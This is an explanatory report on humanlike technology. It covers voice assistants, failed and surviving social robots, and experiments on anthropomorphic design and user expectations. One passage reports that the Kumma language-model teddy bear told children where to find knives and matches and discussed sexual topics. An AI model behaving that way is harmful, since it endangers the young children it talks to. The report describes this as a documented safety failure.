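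People used Alexa every day, so the losses don't show that they had rejected it. Amazon had planned to make money from people shopping by voice, and that plan failed. Its spokeswoman said that more than half of Echo owners had shopped with the device at some point, but wouldn't say how often or how much they bought. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said the sales were negligible.

Shneiderman's argument about the speed of speech was wrong as a forecast of how much people would use voice assistants, but it helps explain why Amazon struggled to make money from them. Speech worked well for requests that earned Amazon nothing, such as setting a timer. It worked badly for shopping, which was supposed to pay for the rest, because buying a raincoat means comparing prices, pictures and reviews, and that is easier on a screen.

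### Teaching Alexa to say less

The losses gave Amazon a reason to make Alexa talk more. Advertisements through the speakers bothered people, so the company limited them, but Alexa also began adding suggestions after answering questions. A writer in Fortune (2024) thought it had begun "to sound more desperate" as it offered things the household had no interest in. Clippy had also interrupted people with unwanted suggestions, but those were at least meant to help the user, while Alexa's were meant to help Amazon.

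Users wanted Alexa to talk less. In 2018 Amazon added an optional Brief Mode, which replaced some of Alexa's spoken confirmations with a short chime. Chrysler's engineers had offered a similar option 35 years earlier, with a screw under the dashboard that changed EVA's spoken reminders to a tone.

A well-designed voice assistant would confirm some requests aloud and carry out others silently. When somebody asks for the lamp to go on, the light is confirmation enough, and a spoken "OK" only delays the conversation they were having. When they ask for a fifteen-minute timer, hearing "fifteen minutes" back tells them the speaker didn't mishear it as fifty. Choosing when to speak has little to do with whether the assistant has a personality, but a chatty personality makes the choice harder to get right, because there is always something more it could say.

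The problem got worse when Amazon rebuilt Alexa with language models, because the new version could and did chat about anything at any length. In early 2026, GeekWire opened a report on a new Alexa setting by asking whether readers were tired of the assistant's "constant chatter" and saying that relief had come at last.

The setting is one of four "personality styles" that Amazon offers for the new Alexa: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. The company describes each as a mix of expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. Sweet is warm and encouraging. Sassy is sarcastic, uses some bleeped swearing, and is unavailable when the children's service is on. Brief, which Amazon calls "our answer to customer requests for shorter, more direct responses", leaves out the small talk. Users choose a style for each device, so a family could have Brief in the kitchen and Sweet in the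 bedroom. They can also keep Alexa's original manner.

When Alexa is set to Brief and a user asks how it's going, it may reply "All systems operational". EVA used to announce nearly the same thing to irritated Chrysler drivers without being asked.

Amazon says that Alexa's personality is among the things customers love most. That may well be true, but the company has not published how many people choose each style, which would be much better evidence than anything it has said. The Brief style does suggest that a good number of customers complained. In the terms used earlier, Brief has *reduced* the personality for those who want less of it, while Sassy gives others more. Amazon had sold celebrity voices, including Samuel L. Jackson's, as paid extras that changed only some of Alexa's replies. The new styles cost nothing, so their use doesn't show whether anyone would pay for a personality.

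### Alexa+ and its hundreds of millions

Amazon announced the rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025. *Amazon's Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* (Outlook Business) reports that it had reached 100,000 people that spring, when some 600 million Alexa devices were in use. Tens of millions joined during a year of early access, and Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. It could spread quickly because people already owned the hardware. Dataconomy (2026) reports that 97% of the company's devices could run it.

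The pricing of Alexa+ makes its popularity hard to interpret. Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month on its own and nothing extra for Prime members (Amazon, 2026). Since Prime starts at about $15 a month, hardly anyone will pay for Alexa+ by itself, so its subscriptions don't measure what people think it is worth. Shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates (Retail Dive, 2026). That could mean they liked the assistant, or that people already thinking of joining were more inclined to try it.

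By October 2026 Amazon (2026) was claiming that "hundreds of millions of customers" used "the new Alexa experiences" and talked to Alexa two to three times more than before. It didn't define "experiences". The claim may include Alexa for Shopping, an assistant within Amazon's store that was called Rufus until May. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers had used it in twelve months. Some of them presumably used it only as Rufus and became Alexa users when Amazon renamed it. Amazon has since put the Alexa name on a line of tablets too, announced in *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026). Alexa is turning into a brand in much the way Jeanie and Erica did.

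The increase in talking is more interesting but ambiguous. People may talk more because better answers invite more questions, or because a conversational assistant takes more turns to do the same job. For example, "turn it down a bit" followed by "no, less than that" counts twice.

An Amazon executive told Modern Retail (2026) that most customers on the Alexa website were having long conversations in which they shared opinions, brainstormed or talked through personal decisions. People using Echo speakers did some of this too, but made more requests that were quick and practical, such as playing music or finding a substitute for an ingredient. Both use the same assistant and language models, yet people conversed more on the website, where they can type and read, than with the speaker, which sounds far more like a person. The humanlike voice seems to have neither encouraged conversation nor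 held it back. What people wanted to talk about depended more on where they were and what they were doing.

### Siri AI and the end of Google Assistant

Apple took longer to rebuild Siri. *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI* (Brome, 2026) reports that "Siri AI", announced in June 2026, has its own app with a history of past conversations. On some iPhones, users can adjust how fast the voice speaks and how expressive it sounds. Adjusting these settings is much less like choosing a companion than picking one of Amazon's four styles is. After trying a test version, Smith (2026) called it "practical but plain" in *iOS 27 preview*.

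The app opens with Siri but lets people switch to ChatGPT, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026). Apple was evidently willing to let customers use another company's assistant inside the app, which makes more sense if they mainly want a good answer than if the character keeps them loyal. Still, the Siri name has lasted fifteen years, longer than Clippy lasted in Office, despite years of jokes about how little Siri understood.

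Google's assistant had the least character to lose, and Google is withdrawing it altogether. The company began removing Google Assistant from phones on 4 September 2026. Simons (2026) found on three of his own phones that the option to switch back from Gemini, Google's chatbot, was disappearing by the end of that month (*Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*). Speakers and smart displays will follow on 2 August 2027, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) notes that owners have about eight months left to switch to Gemini or buy newer hardware.

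Google has removed a product but kept nearly every humanlike feature it had. People will still talk to the same speakers and hear a voice answer in the first person, and the new assistant can hold a longer conversation than the old one could. A list of discontinued products would include the old assistant alongside Cortana without showing this continuity. Because customers can't choose to keep the old assistant, the number of people talking to Gemini in 2027 won't show whether they prefer it.

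### Which layers lasted?

The voice and first-person speech have lasted best. Fifteen years after Siri's debut, all three surviving companies still use them, and none has tried to sell a speaker that calls itself "the system" instead of "I". Kitchens, cars and bedrooms may be niches in Shneiderman's sense, but people spend much of the day in them.

Names have lasted nearly as well where they were useful. Apple and Amazon kept the names Siri and Alexa when they completely changed the underlying technology, though they could easily have chosen new ones. But Google managed without a human name, and Cortana failed despite having one, so a name seems worth keeping once people know it but not worth much before that.

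Personality has been less successful. Apple offers a slider to adjust it, and Amazon offers a menu on which the most significant option turns most of it off. Nass and Reeves might have predicted the menu from their work, since the designers of Microsoft Bob also found that different people liked different characters. But Bob's team never offered a guide that helped with the task without showing much personality.

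Amazon is now trying to add the remaining layer, a lasting relationship. Alexa+ can remember earlier exchanges and carry on a conversation over several days. Amazon calls the assistant "her" and compares talking to it with "engaging with an insightful friend". The old Alexa couldn't converse like that even briefly, and language models make the comparison much less far-fetched. It is less clear whether people want a friend in a device they use as a kitchen timer, and Amazon's own account of what they ask their speakers for has so far given the idea only modest support.

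## Why have so many makers of social robots closed?

Unlike Amazon, which is trying to turn a useful speaker into a companion, the makers of social robots started with a companion and hoped people would find a use for it. A *social robot* is a robot whose main function is interacting with people, so a robot dog counts and a robot vacuum doesn't. Several social robots imitate animals. Their sales show whether people will buy a machine for company, but are weaker evidence about humanlike design.

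### Five robots that went off the market

Cynthia Breazeal, a robotics professor at MIT, founded the company behind Jibo, a talking tabletop robot that could swivel and dance. According to Crowe's *Social robot maker Jibo sells off assets* (2018), the company raised more than $3.5 million from the public in 2014 and nearly $73 million from investors. Deliveries ran late, and the company cancelled its overseas orders because the robot wouldn't work well enough abroad. Jibo went on general sale in October 2017 for $899. Amazon's Echo wasn't on sale when the first backers paid, but by then Amazon and Google offered better voice assistants for a fraction of the price. Hackaday (2019) pointed out that Jibo cost as much as a high-end robot vacuum but didn't clean. The company sold its assets in November 2018. A source told Crowe that "thousands" of Jibos were still working, very few for a company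 that had raised so much.

Kuri was a 20-inch robot on wheels that took photographs, played music and danced. It cost $699. Its maker, Mayfield Robotics, was part of a start-up scheme run by the German engineering company Bosch. Quartz noticed that Kuri's public demonstrations were still heavily scripted long after its launch in January 2017. Mayfield stopped production in July 2018, having shipped only some of its early orders. Crowe's *Kuri robot canceled and operations halted at Mayfield Robotics* (2018) quotes the company as saying that Kuri didn't fit any of Bosch's businesses, and that it had failed to reach a deal with any of "many dozens" of other firms. Mayfield closed that October.

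Anki closed in the spring of 2019 after a deal with an investor fell through. High prices can't explain its closure, since its small robot Vector cost $249, according to Axios' *Failed consumer robot startup Anki shows challenge of kids' tech* (2019). The company had also raised more than $200 million. IEEE Spectrum reported that Anki took in nearly $100 million in 2017 and had sold over 1.5 million robots by late 2018. Only some hundreds of thousands of these were Cozmos, its first robot with a personality. Most of the others were presumably toy cars from its racing game, so the total exaggerates demand for social robots.

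Pepper, a chest-high humanoid on wheels, was the most humanlike of the five. The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank launched it in 2014 as the first robot with "a heart", but made only 27,000 and stopped production in 2020, according to Nussey's *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*. Nussey's sources said Pepper did too little and was unreliable, and that SoftBank had propped up sales by putting the robots in its own phone shops. The price was fairly modest at 198,000 yen (about $1,790), but The Star's *SoftBank halts production of US$1,800 Pepper humanoid robot* (2021) reports that unsold stock had piled up. The developer counts 17,000 sold, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025).

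Pepper is also the clearest example of an expectation gap. Its main selling point was an "emotion engine", but engineers found that the robot switched between emotional states too quickly and unnaturally, according to Fortune (2021). A Scottish supermarket got rid of its Pepper in 2018 because the robot couldn't hear questions properly over ordinary shop noise, according to SF Magazine. That year only 15% of customers were renewing their contracts, according to a Japanese report that Crowe cites. These customers had used the robot for a while, so their decisions are better evidence than the first reactions that sold it.

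The newest of the five, Moxie, was a small blue robot with an expressive cartoon face. Its maker, Embodied, intended it particularly for autistic children, according to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*. Moxie used language models, so it could converse in a way the earlier robots couldn't. Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Its *Closing FAQs* explain that a lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute.

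### Why did they all need another investor?

Mayfield, Anki and Embodied all blamed a deal that didn't happen, and Jibo had also been looking for money or a buyer. These explanations are probably true but incomplete. A company that covers its costs can survive an investor backing out, and investors who had seen the sales figures were declining to put in more money. Anki said even its sales weren't enough "to support a hardware and software business".

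The way the companies charged may have made this worse. A robot sold for a single payment brings in money once but uses the company's servers whenever somebody talks to it, so an owner who got bored with Jibo after a month cost the company less than one who chatted with it every evening. This is an inference, because none of these companies published its server costs. Language models would have raised the cost of each conversation.

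Jibo also had to compete with Amazon, which could afford to lose money on its speakers. Jibo's makers had nothing else to sell.

### Did people get bored, or was there nothing to do?

Critics said that the robots' tricks got old quickly. In IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a researcher who had founded a social robot company largely agreed. He blamed their conversations, which handled one request at a time, so nobody could refer back to yesterday's chat about a holiday in Florida. But he thought people's attachment was real and that better robots would succeed. He compared the failures to Apple's Newton, an unsuccessful handheld computer of the 1990s. Palm released a very popular one soon afterward.

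More than seven years later, no social robot has succeeded the way the Palm did. Moxie could follow a conversation, but its maker, Embodied, still closed. That is some evidence against his explanation but doesn't refute it, because Embodied could have run out of money even if children never tired of the robot.

Records of use over time are better evidence than company closures. *Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children* (Kanda et al., 2004) describes an 18-day trial of two English-speaking robots in a Japanese primary school. The 119 first-year and 109 sixth-year pupils wore electronic tags, so the researchers could record which children approached. Children visited often in the first week, but visits fell sharply in the second. Some kept coming, and those who spent more time with a robot in the second week improved more at English. Some of the children who benefited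 from the robots apparently kept using them, though keener pupils might have improved anyway.

For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why people refused to use them or stopped. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to take to it at first, but that people keep using it only if its functions are relevant to their lives.

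Boredom and a lack of useful functions both reduce use, so a decline alone doesn't show which is responsible. It helps to look at what people stop doing. Suppose a family speaks to its robot twenty times a day in the first week and four times a day in the third month. If all four remaining requests are for timers, and the family asked for four timers a day at the start, then it still uses the timers as much as before, and the robot has too few useful functions. If timer requests have fallen along with requests for jokes, the family had been using the timers partly for fun. Another test is to add a function. If use rises and stays up, that suggests a shortage of functions, but if it rises and then falls again, that suggests novelty.

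Jibo's and Anki's customers very plausibly got bored, but neither company ever published figures that would show how many did or how soon.

### A dog, a seal and a lamp

Sony's robot dog Aibo went on sale in 1999. According to AFP's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026), Sony sold more than 150,000 before discontinuing it in 2006, when business was difficult and the dog looked like a frivolous luxury. Sony brought Aibo back in 2018 and sold 20,000 in six months. The new version costs more than $3,000 in the United States.

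Aibo would be the best example of a *returned* character if Sony had kept selling it. In June 2026, after a review of its services, Sony said it would stop selling the current model in Japan once stocks ran out, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). It planned to keep selling Aibo in the United States, but by late November the robot was sold out and out of production, according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). Sony insists that "the aibo business will continue". It has published sales for the first six months but won't give a total for the eight years, which is consistent with sales slowing.

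Lovot, a furry Japanese robot on wheels, was designed with even less concern for usefulness than Aibo. It doesn't talk or do chores, and is designed mainly to get people to pick it up. Its inventor, Kaname Hayashi, who had earlier worked on Pepper, says that 90% of users still interact with their Lovot after three years, according to Al Bayan's *90 % من مستخدمي «لوفوت» يواصلون التفاعل معه بعد 3 سنوات* (2026). If the figure covers everyone who bought one, it is remarkable, and hard to reconcile with the idea that charm always wears off. But the company benefits from reporting a high figure, and this one would be much less impressive if it left out people who had cancelled their monthly plan.

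Paro, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia, has been sold since the mid-2000s, mostly to care homes and hospitals. To avoid an expectation gap, its designer, Takanori Shibata, chose an animal that hardly anybody has handled. People notice a robot cat's mistakes because they know how a cat should behave, but few know seals well enough to find fault with Paro.

Paro has also faced a stricter test than any of the failed robots. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some spent time with a working Paro, some with one whose robotic features were switched off, and the rest had their usual care. The working robot improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it beat the switched-off one only at getting people to engage with it. A soft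 toy evidently provides a good part of the benefit at a small fraction of the price of a Paro, which costs several thousand dollars.

Unlike the others, ElliQ talks. It looks like a table lamp, with a moving head that lights up but has no face, and it starts conversations with older people who live alone. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving out more than 800 ElliQ robots in 2022. It later reported that users interacted with ElliQ over 30 times a day and that loneliness had fallen by 95%. The loneliness figure is difficult to believe because it comes from users' own reports, with no comparison group. The usage figure is more useful because it suggests that people were still using the device.

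| Robot | Form | Does it talk? | Main buyers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo | Swivelling head with a screen | Yes | Households | Closed 2018 |
| Kuri | Small figure on wheels | No, only sounds | Households | Closed 2018 |
| Cozmo, Vector | Toy vehicle with a face | A little | Households | Closed 2019 |
| Pepper | Humanoid | Yes | Mostly businesses | Production ended 2020 |
| Moxie | Cartoon figure | Yes | Families | Closed 2024 |
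| Aibo | Dog | No | Households | Ended 2006, returned 2018, sold out 2026 |
| Paro | Seal | No | Care homes and hospitals | On sale since the mid-2000s |
| Lovot | Furry creature on wheels | No | Japanese households | On sale since 2019 |
| ElliQ | Lamp | Yes | Older people, often through public agencies | Launched 2022 |

No single feature separates the social robots that lasted from those that didn't. Pepper didn't last, although it was Japanese and sold to businesses. Kuri was more a pet than a butler and didn't talk, but it never properly reached the market. Modest claims come closest to separating the two groups, because the makers of Aibo, Paro and Lovot promise only what a pet can do. However, Cozmo's maker also promised only that, and it closed.

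A buyer or owner who keeps paying probably also helps a robot last. Care homes have budgets for therapy, New York State paid for ElliQ, Lovot's owners pay monthly, and Sony could afford to treat Aibo as a prestige project. Nobody can be confident about this with only nine robots and at least five possible explanations. Still, most of the longest-lasting robots are not humanlike at all, except in the way that pets are when people treat them as family.

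### The vacuum called Meryl Sweep

More than 80% of Roombas, iRobot's disc-shaped robot vacuums, have names, according to the MIT researcher Kate Darling in Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*. Some owners who sent in a broken Roomba turned down a new replacement and asked for their own machine back, "Meryl Sweep" for example. iRobot hadn't given the Roomba a face, a conversational voice or a personality.

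Darling contrasts the Roomba with Marty, a 1.9-metre grey robot that patrolled an American supermarket looking for spills. Marty had a friendly name and large googly eyes, but shoppers disliked it. In a survey by Darling and her colleague Daniella DiPaola, many called it creepy or complained that it followed them and got in their way. Negative Twitter posts about Marty surged most when the shop held a birthday party for it.

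So humanlike design is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to get attached to a robot. Darling explains the different reactions to the Roomba and Marty by social expectations, much as Nass explained Clippy. Part of the reason may simply be that a Roomba cleans its owner's floor, while Marty served the shop and blocked the aisle. It may also matter that owners choose their Roomba's name, whereas the supermarket told shoppers to be fond of Marty.

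iRobot failed even though its robots were useful and loved. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the company's quarterly sales had dropped 44% in a year, to $172 million, and that it had cut its workforce by half after a planned takeover by Amazon fell through. It filed for bankruptcy that December and arranged for its Chinese manufacturer to take it over. By then many rivals were selling good robot vacuums, often for less.

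iRobot's customers went on buying robot vacuums from other companies, so they hadn't rejected the product. When Jibo closed, there was no other maker of talking tabletop robots doing well at its expense. Most people who wanted what Jibo could do bought a smart speaker, and did without the swivelling head.

### A hotel run by robots

The Henn na Hotel ("strange hotel") opened in 2015 beside a theme park near Nagasaki. Robots, including a pair of dinosaurs at reception and a small talking doll in each bedroom, did much of the work. In January 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* that the hotel had got rid of more than half of its 243 robots because they made work for the human staff.

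The bedroom doll repeatedly woke one guest because it mistook his snoring for speech and asked him to repeat himself. It also couldn't answer simple questions that guests' phones could, such as when the theme park opened. Robots with little personality also failed. The luggage carriers could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's roughly 100 rooms, and they broke down in rain or snow.

The hotel shows why humanlike robots are harder to justify in a workplace than at home. When a guest gives up on a concierge robot, a human colleague has to answer the question, so the hotel pays for both. At home, a robot that can't answer is only a disappointment. The hotel kept the robots that worked, along with those that amused people, since guests had come partly to see a robot dinosaur. The case therefore counts as *reduced* rather than *removed*.

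Makers of workplace robots seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. SoftBank now sells the Whiz floor cleaner and, since September 2026, a restaurant robot called Servi Q. SoftBank Robotics' *狭い店舗でも安定、止まらない。次世代配膳ロボット「Servi Q」販売開始* (2026) promotes the robot's ability to pass through a 45-centimetre gap and drive backwards, and its headline does not mention emotion.

### Robot pets, talking toys and humanoids in 2026

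Japanese companies are launching a new round of robot pets. The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) describes Sharp's Poketomo, a palm-sized talking meerkat; Casio's Moflin, a furry creature that seems to grow more expressive the more its owner strokes it; and Mirumi, which clips onto a bag and turns its head at a sound or touch. Casio sold more than 7,000 Moflins in the first few months after its late-2024 launch. That is a respectable start for a robot costing around $400, but Sony's new Aibo also sold well at first, at about that many every two months.

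These pets are smaller and generally cheaper than Jibo or Pepper, and most of their makers promise less. If the pets last, that will support the idea that modest claims help products last. Mirumi may hardly need to keep anyone's interest, since people can enjoy a bag charm without interacting with it for hours.

A company that puts a language model in a toy cannot check in advance everything the toy might say to a young child. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG found that Kumma, a $99 teddy bear using a language model, would tell a child where to find knives and matches and would discuss sexual topics. Its maker, FoloToy, briefly suspended sales. Companies could check every line spoken by earlier robots such as Jibo, but those robots bored people because they had too little to say.

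Humanoid robots have had enormous publicity, but sales are still small. Companies sold about 7,000 worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in Tuoi Tre News' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) compares this with the roughly 542,000 conventional industrial robots installed in 2024, which is more than 75 times as many.

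That count doesn't cover homes. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for housework, at $20,000 or $499 a month. A human operator would steer it remotely through chores it couldn't manage. Orders are weaker evidence of lasting demand than sales, and sales are weaker evidence than owners still using the robot a year later. A housework robot also isn't a social robot as defined here. Its makers give it arms and legs because homes have stairs and door handles, and the same body could do the job without a face or name.

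Some companies do want both. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) reports on lifelike companions and the promise that each "will love you unconditionally". Honda, by contrast, retired its walking humanoid ASIMO and is now developing only a multi-fingered hand, for use in factories from the early 2030s, according to Japan Today's *Honda revives robotics ambitions after ASIMO*. This is dissociation in Mumford's sense, but it counts slightly against Shneiderman's view that factories didn't want humanlike hands.

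### What owners lose when the servers go off

Most of these robots depended on their makers' computers, so unlike a toaster, they could lose functions when the company closed. In a video described by Tangermann, Jibo thanked its owners "for having me around" before its servers shut down in 2019. Afterwards, one owner found that his Jibo still recognised him and would dance on request, but had lost most of its understanding of speech.

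Comments under Crowe's article on Jibo show how much some people minded losing the robot. One owner wrote that it was "like losing a member of the family", and added, "Which was the point, I guess." Another asked how any family could trust a social robot again if a company could switch it off at any time. People who write such comments are the most attached, and Jibo had few owners. But this distrust is a commercial problem for every later company, because a customer who has lost one robot has good reason not to buy another from a start-up.

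Moxie's owners lost the most. The robot had cost $799, and Embodied offered no refunds, though it hoped to repay people who had bought one in the previous 30 days if it found a buyer for the company. That buyer would also get the data Moxie had collected. Owners paying in instalments had to contact their lender. Embodied supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. Software called OpenMoxie later let technically minded owners run the robot from a home computer, although Embodied had said that Moxie could never run without the company's servers.

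Kuri's customers fared relatively well because Mayfield refunded them, including those who already had their robot. Sony stopped repairing the original Aibos in 2014, and owners turned to a repair firm founded by former Sony engineers, which took parts from broken Aibos after a temple had held funerals for them. This time Sony says it will keep providing repairs, spare parts and the online service that stores each dog's memories. It also repairs Aibos that owners can no longer keep and finds them new homes. One rehomed Aibo now wanders around a hospital outside Tokyo, where a doctor says it helps persuade reluctant children to be examined.

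## What do experiments show about humanlike design and what users do?

The supermarket robot Marty annoyed shoppers, while the rehomed Aibo helps to calm children in a hospital. But the two differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much their looks affected people's reactions. Most of the cases described so far, including Tillie's, have the same problem. An experiment can change a machine's face and nothing else. If researchers randomly assign people to the versions, a clear difference between the groups must come from the face.

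It matters what the experiments measure, though. A person may like a character, trust it, work better with its help, pay for it, or come back to it a month later, and can easily do one of these without the others. Liking and trust are the easiest to measure because a questionnaire is enough, but companies mostly need people to pay and come back.

### Liking the guide, following the map

Three small experiments from the early 2000s show that users do not always perform better with the interface they prefer. In *Why Anthropomorphic User Interface Feedback Can Be Effective and Preferred by Users*, Murano compared video clips of a real person with text or pictures offering equivalent help, and every participant tried both.

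Eighteen Italians practised English pronunciation, either with clips of a tutor or with diagrams showing where to put the tongue. They corrected their mistakes in fewer attempts with the tutor. Fifty-five beginners learning Unix, an operating system controlled by typed commands, also did better when a person on video spoke the command than when they read it in a window. Both groups preferred the video.

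In the third experiment, 53 people had to find their way on foot to unfamiliar places. They did better with a map and written directions than with a video of somebody telling them the way. But they rated the map only slightly higher, at 6.74 out of 9 against 6.42 for the video, because many liked the idea of having "someone" give them directions.

Murano thought the videos helped because people respond socially to computers, as Nass and Reeves had argued. A simpler explanation for pronunciation is that learners can copy a mouth they can see. A map shows the whole route at once, while people have to remember spoken directions. The videos showed a real human, so the results may not apply to artificial characters. Xiao and colleagues tested an artificial talking face with a text editor and found that the face made students no faster.

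### What do the pooled studies show?

*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. This helps when each one is as small as Murano's. It covers 108 samples, with 11,053 people in all, from research on service robots and chatbots. People who saw a machine as more humanlike were also more willing to use it. The correlation was 0.35, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. Perceived humanlikeness and willingness to use the machine therefore share about 12% of their variation (0.35 squared).

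Blut and colleagues measured how humanlike people *found* the robot, so this is a finding about anthropomorphism, in the sense used earlier. The causation could also run the other way, since people who get good service from a robot may then rate it as more humanlike. People who found a robot humanlike also tended to find it intelligent (0.54) and useful (0.32). The link with trust was weaker (0.19), and there was no reliable link with rapport. So if human-likeness does make people more willing to use a robot, it is probably because the robot seems more capable, and rapport probably has little to do with it.

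Making a chatbot's design more humanlike doesn't always make it seem much more human to users. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of a financial-advice chatbot on about 1,250 people. They ranged from "bot#15789", which had a picture of a computer and a distant manner, to "David", which had a photograph and a more human way of writing. Which version people got explained only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike they found the chatbot.

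A share of 1.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. If a name and a photograph make people more willing to use a chatbot only by making it seem more humanlike, the correlation between the design and people's willingness is roughly 0.13 × 0.35, or less than 0.05, which is close to nothing. For the physical features of robots, Blut and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 with perceived human-likeness, so the same calculation gives 0.18. These figures come from different studies and the assumption is a big one, but a body still seems to affect willingness far more than a name and a photograph do.

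A name could help for reasons other than making an automated agent seem human. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) point out that an earlier meta-analysis credited names with giving automated agents a human touch, although customers also respond better to human employees who use names. Employees are already human, so their names must have some other effect, perhaps making the service feel more personal.

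Humanlike design also hasn't made customers respond to machines as they do to staff. Miederer, Roschk and Hosseinpour (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, write that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) combined studies of humanlike design itself in robots and found that humanlike features generally improved people's reactions to a robot but not their performance on tasks, much as with Murano's walkers. Some roboticists suspect that a robot can seem creepy if it is *too* humanlike, an idea they call the uncanny valley. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* covers 49 studies with 3,556 people, but too few of the studies used very humanlike robots to settle the matter.

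### Sales calls and angry customers

Few experiments measure real purchases. In one that did, Luo and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot make sales calls. It sold well as long as customers didn't know it was a machine. When it said so at the start of the call, far fewer people bought anything.

The voice was equally humanlike in both cases, and only the customers' beliefs changed. This makes the experiment rather poor evidence for humanlike design as most companies use it. Users know that Siri and Erica are machines, so their makers can't count on sales that come from mistaking a machine for a person.

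Crolic and colleagues (2022) found that customers who were already angry when they reached a chatbot were less satisfied if it was more humanlike. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of humanlike design in language models, attributes such reactions to the expectation gap. This should concern banks and airlines, because many people contact customer service only when something has gone wrong.

Both experiments tested chatbots much more limited than today's, so the size of the effects may have changed. Expectations could still explain the effects, and two older experiments show how that would work.

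### How the expectation gap works

In both experiments, a hidden human played the part of the computer. John Carroll ran the first at Virginia Tech, and ATM Marketplace described it in 2003. People worked on a database at one computer while a researcher watched from another and sent advice that popped up on their screens. They soon grew frustrated with the computer for judging their methods, but they also began to assume it was cleverer than it was. When it fell short, they became even angrier. Carroll thought that once software behaves even slightly like a human, people "don't have a good way of drawing the line".

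The article gives no figures and mentions no comparison group. Some of the anger may have been about the criticism itself, which people might have resented just as much in a plain error message.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested expectations more directly in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They told participants that a chatbot would help them plan a trip from Montreal. Depending on the group, they likened it to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A fifth group got no description. Everyone then chatted by text with one of five customer-support workers, who all used the same database of hotels and flights and didn't know which description the participant had seen. The quality of the help therefore differed between groups only by chance.

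The first three rows of the table come from this experiment, which had 140 participants. The last row comes from another 80 people, who read a description but never used the agent. All scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Usability people expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability they reported afterwards | 4.02 | 3.58 |
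| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it, from the description alone | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The agent's description raises or lowers what people expect of it. Their conversations with it are much the same either way, and the researchers found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used. People then judge the agent against their expectations, so help that would seem ordinary from an agent described as a "professional" seems impressive from one described as a "toddler".

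The "professional" still exceeded people's expectations, but by less than the others did. Its usability ratings rose from 3.10 before the conversation to 3.58 after it. Khadpe and colleagues therefore showed that high expectations reduce the credit an agent gets for working well, which is a milder effect than the anger Carroll described. A product that fails, as Pepper did in a noisy supermarket, presumably fares much worse.

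A follow-up tested five descriptions of the agent, with about 20 people for each. Willingness to keep using the agent averaged 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. But there was no clear difference between a middle schooler, a student, a recent graduate and the professional, which suggests that describing an agent slightly more modestly has little effect.

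The last row of the table helps explain why companies oversell. As a made-up example, suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people try a chatbot described as a "professional" and half of them stay, which makes 150 users. If only 100 try one described as a "toddler" and 80% stay, it has 80 users. Overselling brings in more users, even though it leaves more people dissatisfied. It is less profitable when each disappointed customer costs the company a lot, as with a robot that people can return for a refund.

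Warmth had different effects from ability. People who expected a warm agent were more willing to cooperate with it and wrote more, about 101 words compared with 82, but they were no more willing to keep using it.

A toddler is just as human as a travel executive, so these experiments tested the effect of promised ability rather than of seeming human. Humanlike design creates an expectation gap only if a name, a face or a friendly manner makes people expect more ability. People given no description expected a usability of 2.99, nearly as high as those who had read about an executive or a professional, so a plain design may not prevent the gap.

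### A friendlier chatbot in six countries

Newer experiments can test this with a real language model instead of a hidden human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Although the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human, 68% of participants found it humanlike. When asked why or why not, participants mostly mentioned how well the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul.

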